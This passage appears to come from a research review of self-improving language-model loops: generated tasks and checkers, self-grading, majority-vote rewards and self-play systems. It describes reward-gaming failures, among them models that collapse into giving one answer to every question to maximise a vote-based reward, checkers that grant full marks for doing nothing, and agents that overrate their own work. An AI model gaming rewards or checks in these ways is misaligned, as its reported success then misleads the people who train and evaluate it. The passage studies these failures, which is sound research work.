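One possible remedy is to have agents attempt each task from the instruction alone before anyone trains on it. *Agent-World* (2026) keeps a task only if an agent succeeds at least twice. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), a mix of open models makes six attempts at each task, half of them with hints. If the checker is sound, a success is good evidence that the instruction is complete. But requiring successes favours tasks with lax checkers, just as requiring an example solution did. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a more balanced approach of running each task to look for missing inputs and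 testing the checker on incomplete work, unwanted changes and acceptable alternatives.

### Better tasks, better grades or more exploration?

The comparison with PAE changes three things at once. The new proposer explores the environment, it writes tests as well as instructions, and those tests replace the model judge. In this comparison, PAE's judge was the same 8B model that attempted the tasks, whereas PAE's original experiments on live websites used Claude 3 Sonnet or a vision model. Some of PAE's poor results may therefore come from weak judging.

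This is especially likely in Airline. The untrained agent succeeded on only 2.5% of its attempts at the test tasks there, so even a judge that labelled 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly would have a precision of only about 19%. PAE would then mostly be copying failures, however good its tasks were.

The distillation results give a rough idea of how much the tasks matter when the grades don't count. The methods differ by 2.1 points in distillation and 10.6 points in self-improvement. The additional 8.5 points can't all be credited to grading, because impossible tasks also do more damage when the agent has no teacher. Separating the two causes would require running the Self-Challenging tasks with the 8B judge, or PAE's tasks with a much better judge.

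Exploration may matter more than the full task format. Nearly three quarters of the new method's average advantage over PAE comes from Web Browsing, where the score rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In that environment, the proposer is prompted to explore for ten rounds and to write an instruction and an expected answer, but not an example solution or failure cases. The full format was tested mainly in Retail, where the gain over PAE was 3.2 points.

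Zhou and colleagues also compared their Calculation tasks with a set that had more human input. For each group of tools, they wrote five examples modelled on the benchmark's test tasks and had the 8B model write variations. The model then tried to solve each variation 16 times. The team kept the tasks where 25% to 50% of the tries agreed on an answer, used that answer as the reference, and inspected the tasks by hand. An agent trained on 800 of these tasks did better than one trained on 800 self-made tasks. The gap is hard to interpret because the human-guided tasks were both more carefully checked and more like the test tasks.

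The agent's learning was also rather specific to each environment. A single model trained on tasks from all four environments averaged 23.0%, slightly less than the 23.5% for four separately trained models. When Zhou and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that the agents had mostly picked up the quirks of each environment. For example, they had learned to ask shop customers for their email and postcode before opening an account, and to name the arguments when calling a particular hotel function. These habits are useful, but they would not help much with a new set of tools.

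### Do audited tasks train better agents?

Software tasks that people originally wrote allow a cleaner test of task quality. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection in which the agent reads a bug report and hidden tests grade its fix. The tests come from the project's own repair. Before the audit, the only guarantee was that the repaired code passed these tests and the broken code failed them, which is much the same as Code-as-Task's solution filter.

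Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined the tests line by line for requirements that the agent could not have known about. They counted a suspected requirement only if one of them could write a reasonable fix that the test rejected. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 of the flagged requirements, and both agreed with the models on 33, so most but not all of the verdicts look right.

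Faulty tasks were easy to mistake for hard ones. In the team's training sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9B model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The fault was often in the instruction, as with the thermostat. After the team added the missing requirement to some of these tasks, the model solved them about two more times in eight attempts. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

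The team then trained the 9B model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. The scores are pass@1 percentages on two held-out benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

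Training on the audited tasks gave better results on both benchmarks than training on the original tasks. The differences were modest, and individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain across the two than every original run. On a separate set of development tasks, the model trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% and then fell to 48.0%, while the one trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. Faulty tasks may therefore be one cause of the rise and fall seen in other loops.

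Replacing the tasks that the model never solves is an easy and common alternative to an audit. The resulting set produced the highest training reward of all the sets, but its held-out results were no better on average than those of the original tasks. As the REINFORCE formula implies, never-solved tasks mostly waste time. The harmful tasks are those with a faulty test that some attempts happen to pass. About a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model learned from came from such tasks.

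In one such task, the model had to add a warning about an outdated type of input. The bug report didn't include the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently, so training rewarded the model for guessing the phrasing.

### Can models now write reliable checkers?

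A checker has to run and return the correct result. In *SCALECUA* (2026), a pipeline of several agents writes tasks for computer-use agents, and 94.5% of its checking functions are executable. That figure doesn't measure whether their results are correct. Both requirements may be harder to meet when a task comes without a solution.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Veritas*. They asked a coding agent to write a checker for a task before anyone had attempted it. The agent was given the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution or official tests. *Veritas* adds three kinds of help: a list of the evidence available to the checker, a searchable library of rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checkers that are neither too strict nor too lenient.

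An airline customer service example shows what the library is for. A silver member books a basic economy flight and wants all her free baggage. Claude Code saw that no basic economy passenger in the existing bookings had a bag, and wrote a checker that required zero bags. The correct number was one, so the checker rejected a correct booking. With the *Veritas* additions, Claude Code found a rule that links free baggage to membership level, and its new checker accepted the booking.

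Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with those of the official checkers on four benchmarks, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official verdict looked unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as a wrong one. This matters most on Terminal-Bench, where the ordinary agents lost points mainly by failing to deliver a working checker. One of them left 67 of 189 attempts without a verdict, compared with 7 for *Veritas*. All of the checkers in this table came from the same model, GLM-5.2.

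| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Best of seven ordinary agents | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Airline and bank customer service | 58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 138 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

*Veritas* came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead of 0.03 to 0.08 is no larger than the variation between runs, since two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08. The choice of model also matters. With Qwen3.7-Plus, *Veritas* reached 0.68 and 0.71 on the last two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it did worse than OpenAI's own coding agent on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

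The difference between the first two rows and the last two is more important than the ranking. Zhang and colleagues had developed their method on tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench, and added the other two benchmarks only after finishing it. Agreement was much lower there, at least with GLM-5.2. (*Veritas* also scored 92% and 98% on two tests of choosing the better of two responses. Those are easier in one respect, since the agent reads both responses before writing the checker.)

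On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* checkers' main mistake was rejecting correct solutions. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by definition in this test. They rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the wrong attempts that the researchers made by cutting short or damaging a correct solution.

Even a strict checker can leave an agent training on mostly wrong attempts if few of its attempts are correct. If a checker passes 45% of correct attempts and 11% of wrong ones, 80% of the attempts it passes are correct when half of all attempts are, but only 31% when one in ten is. It would also reject most of the correct attempts. Real failures may also be harder to spot than artificially damaged files.

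The official checkers tended to make the opposite mistake. On six Terminal-Bench tasks, they accepted damaged results that violated a stated requirement. On τ²-bench, the checkers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one attempt with a step missing or a detail slightly wrong, and those for 23 airline tasks gave full marks for doing nothing. Zhou and colleagues had found the same problem in an earlier version of that benchmark and removed 40% of its airline tasks.

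On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues mostly looked for wrong work that the official tests accepted, not for correct alternatives that the tests rejected, so their results don't show that human-made checkers are generally too lenient. The SWE-Gym audit looked for both kinds of error and found plenty of each. Even widely used benchmarks need extensive repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) corrected or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Some of the measured disagreement between generated and official checkers may therefore come from errors in the official ones.

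Agents are also too lenient when they check work they have just finished. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The agents almost always tested their solutions, but they noticed only 61% of the wrong ones. When they found no error, the solution was correct about half the time. A likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands a task tests its work against the same misunderstanding. Code-as-Task could have the same problem, because one model writes the instruction, the solution and the checker.

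Nobody has yet trained an agent with the *Veritas* checkers, so it is unclear how much better agreement would improve the agent. The SWE-Gym audit suggests that the benefit could be hard to detect. It added tests that caught a quarter of the false positives, and retraining with the added tests made no detectable difference to the held-out scores. But the held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes, so an agent that had learned to write fewer wrong fixes might not have scored any higher.

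## How well can a model grade itself, and what does training on its own grades achieve?

A model can often grade its own work well enough to improve for a while, but training on those grades rarely matches training on true answers. Most of the evidence comes from maths and logic questions with known answers, which researchers withhold during training and then use to check the model's grades. The questions are mostly sound, so these experiments show the effects of weak grading separately from those of bad tasks.

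### The generation-verification gap

Self-grading can only help if a model's judgment picks out its better attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model's outputs become when the model's own judgment filters them:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g)=J(\pi_g)-J(\pi),\qquad \pi_g(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat R_g(x,y)\big)$$

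Here $\pi$ is the model that answers, $g$ is the model that grades, and $J$ is the average true score. The weight $w$ depends on the grade and, in the simplest case, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so $\pi_g$ contains only the answers that passed. In self-improvement, $\pi$ and $g$ are the same model.

In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. Three of its five answers are right, so its accuracy is 60%. The judge passes two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, so the passed answers are 66.7% accurate and the gap is 6.7 points. A model that learned to imitate the passed answers perfectly would improve by that amount.

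For a judge that only passes or fails attempts, the gap is the judge's precision minus the model's success rate. Write $p$ again for the success rate, and $r$ and $f$ for the shares of correct and wrong attempts that the judge passes. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(r-f)}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

The gap is zero if the attempts are all right or all wrong, or if the judge passes right and wrong attempts equally often.

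### Why the same judge fails on hard tasks

As with the web judges, precision drops when fewer attempts are correct, and the gap can shrink too. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 82% of the attempts it passes are correct. If only 5% of all attempts are correct, the figure drops to 19%.

Filtering still helps here, since 19% is nearly four times 5%. But the gap has shrunk from 32 points to 14, even assuming the judge is no worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

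Luo and colleagues studied terminal agents that test their own solutions, and the formula fits these agents closely. The table shows percentages for the weakest agent and one of the strongest.

| Agent | First solutions that were correct | Correct ones passed | Wrong ones missed | Passed ones that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 92.6 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 91.5 | 50.4 | 64.2 |

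The formula predicts 29.5% and 63.8% for the last column. GPT-5.5 missed a larger share of its wrong solutions than the small model did, but the solutions it passed were twice as likely to be correct because it produced fewer wrong ones. If only 12% of its solutions had been correct, about 20% of those passing the same checks would have been correct.

Checking was more useful for finding errors than for confirming success. When the ten agents in the study reported an error, they were right 93% of the time on average. They repaired about half of the errors they found, with rates ranging from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Average accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. So an agent's checks can help it finish a task even when its verdict of "no error" would make a poor training signal.

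### Which models and tasks have a gap?

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families before instruction training, using 128 answers per question. The smallest models had no gap under almost every method of judging, although they could answer some of the questions. The relative gap divides the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. For larger models, it grew steadily with pre-training compute, but only under some methods of judging, such as having the model reason before giving a score out of ten. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

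One reason is that a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. On school maths problems, Qwen-2-72B raised the accuracy of the 0.5B model's answers by 24.9 points by filtering them, but raised the accuracy of its own answers by only 2.4 points. When the 0.5B model filtered the 72B model's answers, their accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

The gap also depends on the type of task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against.

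On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest model had a gap, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points, while the models up to 7B gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of maths checking in pre-training but little Sudoku checking. A task that is easy to verify in principle can therefore still be hard for a particular model to verify.

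They also ran the loop repeatedly on school maths with Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap predicted, because the models also learned to write answers in the required format. A first-round rise in score may therefore come partly from better formatting.

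### How much does a model miss?

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured how much of the possible improvement models miss when they choose among their own answers. The test used 86 problems from AIME, a US school maths competition with whole-number answers. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight attempts was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but when the model had to choose one of the eight, it chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement.

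The better of the two models left more correct answers unchosen, and Jain concludes that the problem grows with capability, but two models are weak evidence for that. A better model may also leave more correct answers unchosen just because it produces more of them, though the relative gap could still be rising. Jain found that a stronger judge from another family added 3.5 points and a weaker one subtracted 2.3, but on 86 problems these are differences of only three and two answers.

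Games allow a similar comparison for single actions. In *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses a move and predicts its reward, while a program records the true reward without revealing it. Over 116,117 moves, seven models correctly predicted whether a move would earn anything 82% to 88% of the time in five of the seven games. These figures overstate the models' skill, because many moves earn nothing. Accuracy fell to 66.5% in a game about working out an opponent's strategy, and to 49.6% in a chess game that requires the exact positions of many pieces. In the chess game, the models predicted a reward but earned none on 36.5% of moves.

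More accurate predictions did not lead to more improvement. The models kept either the full record of earlier games or a summary of it. Shi and colleagues tested them after every three games and found a correlation of −0.01 between prediction accuracy and the next change in score. Each test covered only three games, so noise could be hiding a modest link. The link could also be missing because a model can recognise a good move without working out what to do differently in a new position.

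Shi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on its own games, keeping the moves it had scored highly and dropping or correcting the others. The results varied widely:

- In the opponent-strategy game, its score rose from 0 to a peak of 30 and stayed above zero at 18 of the 19 later checkpoints.
- In Plants-vs-Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 at the first checkpoint and was still 6 at the last.
- In Minesweeper, Tetris and an arithmetic game, it never scored a point.
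- In Snake and the chess game, it made small gains at a few checkpoints.

Shi and colleagues could not tell whether the drop in Plants-vs-Zombies came from bad grades, from overfitting, or from the practice games being easier than the test games.

### Training on self-made grades against training on true ones

A Google study, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer comparison by changing only the grades. Models solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. For example, if Ann says that she and Bob are both knaves, she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. She must be a knave, so her statement is a lie and Bob is a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and every extra person doubles the number of possibilities.

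The models received the puzzles without solutions. Qi and colleagues compared several ways of producing grades against oracle supervision, which means training with true answers or a correct grader. Except where noted, they trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

In the simplest variant, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one sixteen times. It accepts a solution if at least 60% of its verdicts are favourable, rejects it if at least 60% are unfavourable, and discards it otherwise. The training then uses pairs of an accepted solution $y_w$ and a rejected solution $y_l$ to the same puzzle. The method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises the average over all pairs of

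$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_0$. The effect is to make accepted solutions more likely relative to rejected ones.

The other variants build on this one. With revision, the model criticises and rewrites its solution for up to four rounds, and each pair consists of a rejected solution and the accepted rewrite. With iteration, the updated model repeats the simple procedure on the same puzzles. With a curriculum, the updated model moves on to puzzles with four or five people. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B in percent.

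| Training | Self-made grades | True grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| One round with revision | 42.2 | – |
| Three rounds on the same puzzles | 44.1 | – |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Every variant improved performance, but none reached the oracle's score. Qi and colleagues compare all of them with the oracle's 53.3%, which comes from two stages of training. Under the same training procedure, a model trained on self-made grades scores 5.9 points lower than one trained on the oracle's grades after one round, and 8.5 points lower with the curriculum.

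The order of the grading methods also mattered. A self-graded stage followed by an oracle stage on the harder puzzles scored 53.3%, the same as two oracle stages, while an oracle stage followed by a self-graded one scored at most 48.0%. This suggests saving true answers for the later, harder tasks if they are scarce.

### Why the small model barely moved

Self-grading did much more for the larger models. The table shows accuracy in percent after one round of training.

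| Model | Untrained | Self-made grades | With revision | True grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The self-made scores come from the best of four acceptance thresholds, and choosing the best one requires some true answers. The other three thresholds made the 1B model worse.

A test of the judges helps explain the difference. Qi and colleagues had the 1B and 4B models each judge 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. The 4B model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the wrong ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. The 1B model accepted 16 correct solutions and 15 wrong ones.

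It may seem odd that such a weak judge could raise accuracy by almost ten points. Part of the answer may be that the training uses pairs. A pair with two right or two wrong solutions gives no clear push in either direction. If the judge is equally accurate on all puzzles, the ratio of correctly ordered to wrongly ordered pairs among the rest is

$$\frac{r(1-f)}{f(1-r)}$$

The success rate $p$ cancels out, so hard puzzles do not fill the training data with bad examples as they do in imitation. For the 4B model the ratio is about 1.5, so 60% of these pairs favor the correct solution. For the 1B model the ratio is 1.1, so 52% do. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, which puts the ratio above 7. These figures come from small samples, but they fit the training results.

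Revision also requires some skill. When the 4B model rewrote 100 solutions once, it corrected 27 wrong ones and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected.

The 12B model's near-tie with the oracle is the best evidence that self-grading could become sufficient as models grow. But one round of true grades added only 6.1 points to this model, which left little room for a gap, and the paper reports no two-stage oracle result for it. The pattern also differs between model families. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with self-made grades, with or without revision, and to 30.6% with true grades. Qi and colleagues trained no model larger than 12B, which is small by current standards.

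Gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 general reasoning questions, many of them without checkable answers. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on competition maths problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on maths with tables, but did not improve on school maths. Doubling the number of questions brought little further improvement and lowered some scores. They suspect the model could not tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, although the change of questions may also have contributed.

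### Majority vote as the grade

A model can also grade itself without judging its answers at all. It attempts the same question many times, takes the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that agrees with it:

$$\hat R(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ gives the most common answer among } y_1,\dots,y_N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This works to the extent that correct attempts agree with each other more than wrong ones do.

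In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of human-written maths problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak with each training set. With two of the sets, this peak matched reinforcement learning with true answers.

On DAPO, the third and hardest set, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the score the other model eventually reached, and then collapsed. The same happened on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

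As accuracy collapsed, the model's own reward jumped. This is the stall in which $\hat J$ rises while $J$ falls. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer each time.

This can happen even when the model's reasoning is sound. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it gets full marks for both answers.

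The reward would not move the model out of this state, because the REINFORCE update is zero when all attempts earn the same reward.

The vote can also reward wrong answers on individual questions long before any collapse. Suppose 12 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, 8 give the right one and the rest give various other answers. The 12 earn the reward, so the wrong answer becomes more common in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this kind of training drives the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not it is correct.

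### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward to train models on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of competition problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

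The AIME result is surprising because the vote chose the right answer on only 37% of the problems at the start. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Even when the vote is wrong, it correctly gives 0 to every wrong attempt that differs from it, and this model's wrong answers varied widely.

The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is. On every problem where the vote was wrong, only wrong attempts received a 1, and any correct attempt received a 0. A simpler explanation for most of the gain on AIME is that single attempts caught up with the vote, which was already right on 37% of the problems. Some of the gain may also come from tidier answers. When a smaller model trained on the easiest competition problems, its responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620.

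Catching up with the original majority vote doesn't explain all of the improvement. On another competition set, the smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that vote's accuracy. The vote also improved as the model learned, at least where the model started out well. The gain was 45 points on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on test questions and saw no collapse. They suggest that with only 30 problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each and then has nothing left to learn from. A large set would keep supplying problems on which the model's attempts disagree, which would push it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

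### Can the collapse be prevented?

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on DAPO:

- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out tests, so true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find the right moment.
- Taking the votes once, from the original model, made training much more stable. Giving the same answer to every question no longer pays when the labels are fixed.
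- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse over three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of true-answer training on the full set. The share of attempts that agreed was enough to identify the easy problems, so this needed no true answers.

The fixed labels did about as well as the constantly updated ones. This seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' view that updating the vote is a key reason for the gains. However, the two results come from different problems and training lengths, so both could be right in their own setting.

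Later methods watch for signs that the right answer is disappearing from the vote, or compare the model's answers across reworded versions of the question. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks the candidate answers with a tool, which can stop a common wrong answer from winning the vote.

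Researchers still can't say in advance when a vote will be reliable enough. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says the field hasn't settled when training without true answers works, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that there is no formal framework for this question. The problem also affects loops in which a model invents questions and votes on the answers, where the questions may be faulty too.

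### Does the model learn anything new?

Training a model on its own grades may teach it to solve new problems, or it may make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. Sharpening raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but doesn't change the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, so comparing these two measures is one way to tell the effects apart.

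Qi and colleagues found this pattern. Over three rounds, Gemma 3 4B's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On competition maths, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%.

The puzzle result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a puzzle with two people has only four possible answers. Random guessing, with 32 tries per puzzle, would solve about 60% of this test. The maths answers are much harder to guess, but a model that already solves 93.8% of the problems has little room to show new abilities.

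Song and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training on its own grades can narrow what a model can do. On school maths, their 7B model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. They suggest that the model misgrades rare correct answers, so training gradually removes them from its output.

The best evidence on the other side is that the model in Zuo and colleagues' experiment ended up better than its original majority answers. But this could also be sharpening, because a correct answer that appeared in two of 16 attempts would lose the vote even though the model could already produce it.

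Sharpening is still valuable, since users normally want the first attempt to be right. It may also occur when the grades come from a source other than the model itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites evidence that reinforcement learning in general may mostly sharpen existing behaviour unless the model explores more widely.

It also doesn't explain why these loops stall so early. On 11 AIME problems, GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct answer but then chose a wrong one. In the puzzle experiment, training with true grades took the 4B model well past the point where its own grades had stopped helping. In both cases the model could produce better answers than it could reliably select.

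## Why do loops that invent their own problems level off?

Loops that invent their own problems seem to level off for two reasons. The questions can get worse from round to round, until the solver is learning wrong answers to faulty or repetitive questions and its scores fall. Scores can also level off while the questions stay sound, but researchers understand this case much less well.

Most of the evidence comes from two systems released in 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Both reward the proposer for questions that are difficult but not impossible for the solver. Absolute Zero finds the right answers by running code, while R-Zero takes a majority vote among the solver's answers.

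### Absolute Zero: code problems with computed answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write and solve problems about short Python programs. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. Given the input [1, 2, 3], it returns 12. A program like this can produce three kinds of problem:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
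- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Here [6] would also be correct, because the program returns 12 for it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

For the first two kinds, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times, and that output becomes part of the problem. The proposer can still write a dull problem, but not one with a wrong answer. (An induction problem can still be ambiguous if the description is poor.)

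Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{AZ}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If three of ten attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is 0.7. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Favoring such hard problems is fairly safe here because every deduction or abduction problem has a solution.

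The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a 7B coding model's average on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had trained only on code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for the 3B model, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B.

Some of this improvement may come from learning to answer questions in the expected way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.8 after training in the loop, nearly the same as the 46.7 scored by its developers' instruction-tuned version.

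### What limits Absolute Zero?

Training the proposer raised the general-purpose model's score by only 1.4 points, from 45.4 to 46.8. Showing the proposer some of its earlier problems and asking for something different mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without that step.

Other attempts to improve the problems also failed. Zhao and colleagues tried to make them harder by requiring new programs to build on old ones, but the proposer often just returned the old program's output, so that $f(g(x))=g(x)$ and the problem was no harder than before. This result comes from a side experiment that the team dropped, though later papers sometimes cite it as a general tendency of Absolute Zero.

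They also replaced the self-made starting programs with ones from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off in about the same place, and maths scores were lower.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether Absolute Zero lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They compared the 3B and 7B coding models before and after the loop. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts per problem, but the base models did slightly better when allowed many, though this second difference was not statistically significant. The loop may not have reduced the range of problems the models could solve, but there is no sign that it expanded that range. This looks like sharpening, as in the experiments with self-made grades.

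Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the loop can't produce solutions outside the base model's range. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A solution that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts is technically within its range, but too rare to find in practice.

The solver's outputs became less varied during training. This may be one cause of the plateau, because the solver learns little from attempts that all turn out the same way. Chae and colleagues tried rewarding the proposer most for problems that the solver got right 50% of the time, but this lowered final accuracy by 2%.

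### R-Zero: questions labelled by vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used that same 50% target without a program to supply the answers. They made two copies of a model and trained them in turn. The proposer writes a maths question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the label, the proposer's reward is

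$$r_{\text{RZ}}=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. With three of ten answers in agreement, this gives 0.6 before the penalty, compared with 0.7 in Absolute Zero for three successes in ten. The maximum of 1 comes when exactly half the answers agree.

In Absolute Zero, $s$ is the share of attempts that are correct, whereas in R-Zero, $\hat p$ is only the share that match the majority answer. R-Zero's proposer can therefore earn the full reward even when the majority is wrong.

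This creates a conflict between making questions difficult and labeling them accurately. When nine answers in ten agree, the majority answer is fairly likely to be right, but the reward is only 0.2. When five in ten agree, the reward is five times as large, but the label is much less trustworthy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

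Faulty questions benefit from the same reward, because a missing condition can split the solver's answers much as real difficulty does.

Huang and colleagues expected a filter to help with this. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, and very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. The filter improved the 4B model's maths score from 47.35 to 49.07, but it also discards questions with high agreement, which are most likely to be sound.

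### An early peak, then a decline

The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The last column gives the share of the 4B model's labels that were correct, according to Google's Gemini.

| Round | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct labels, 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 | – |
| 1 | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 | 71.0 |
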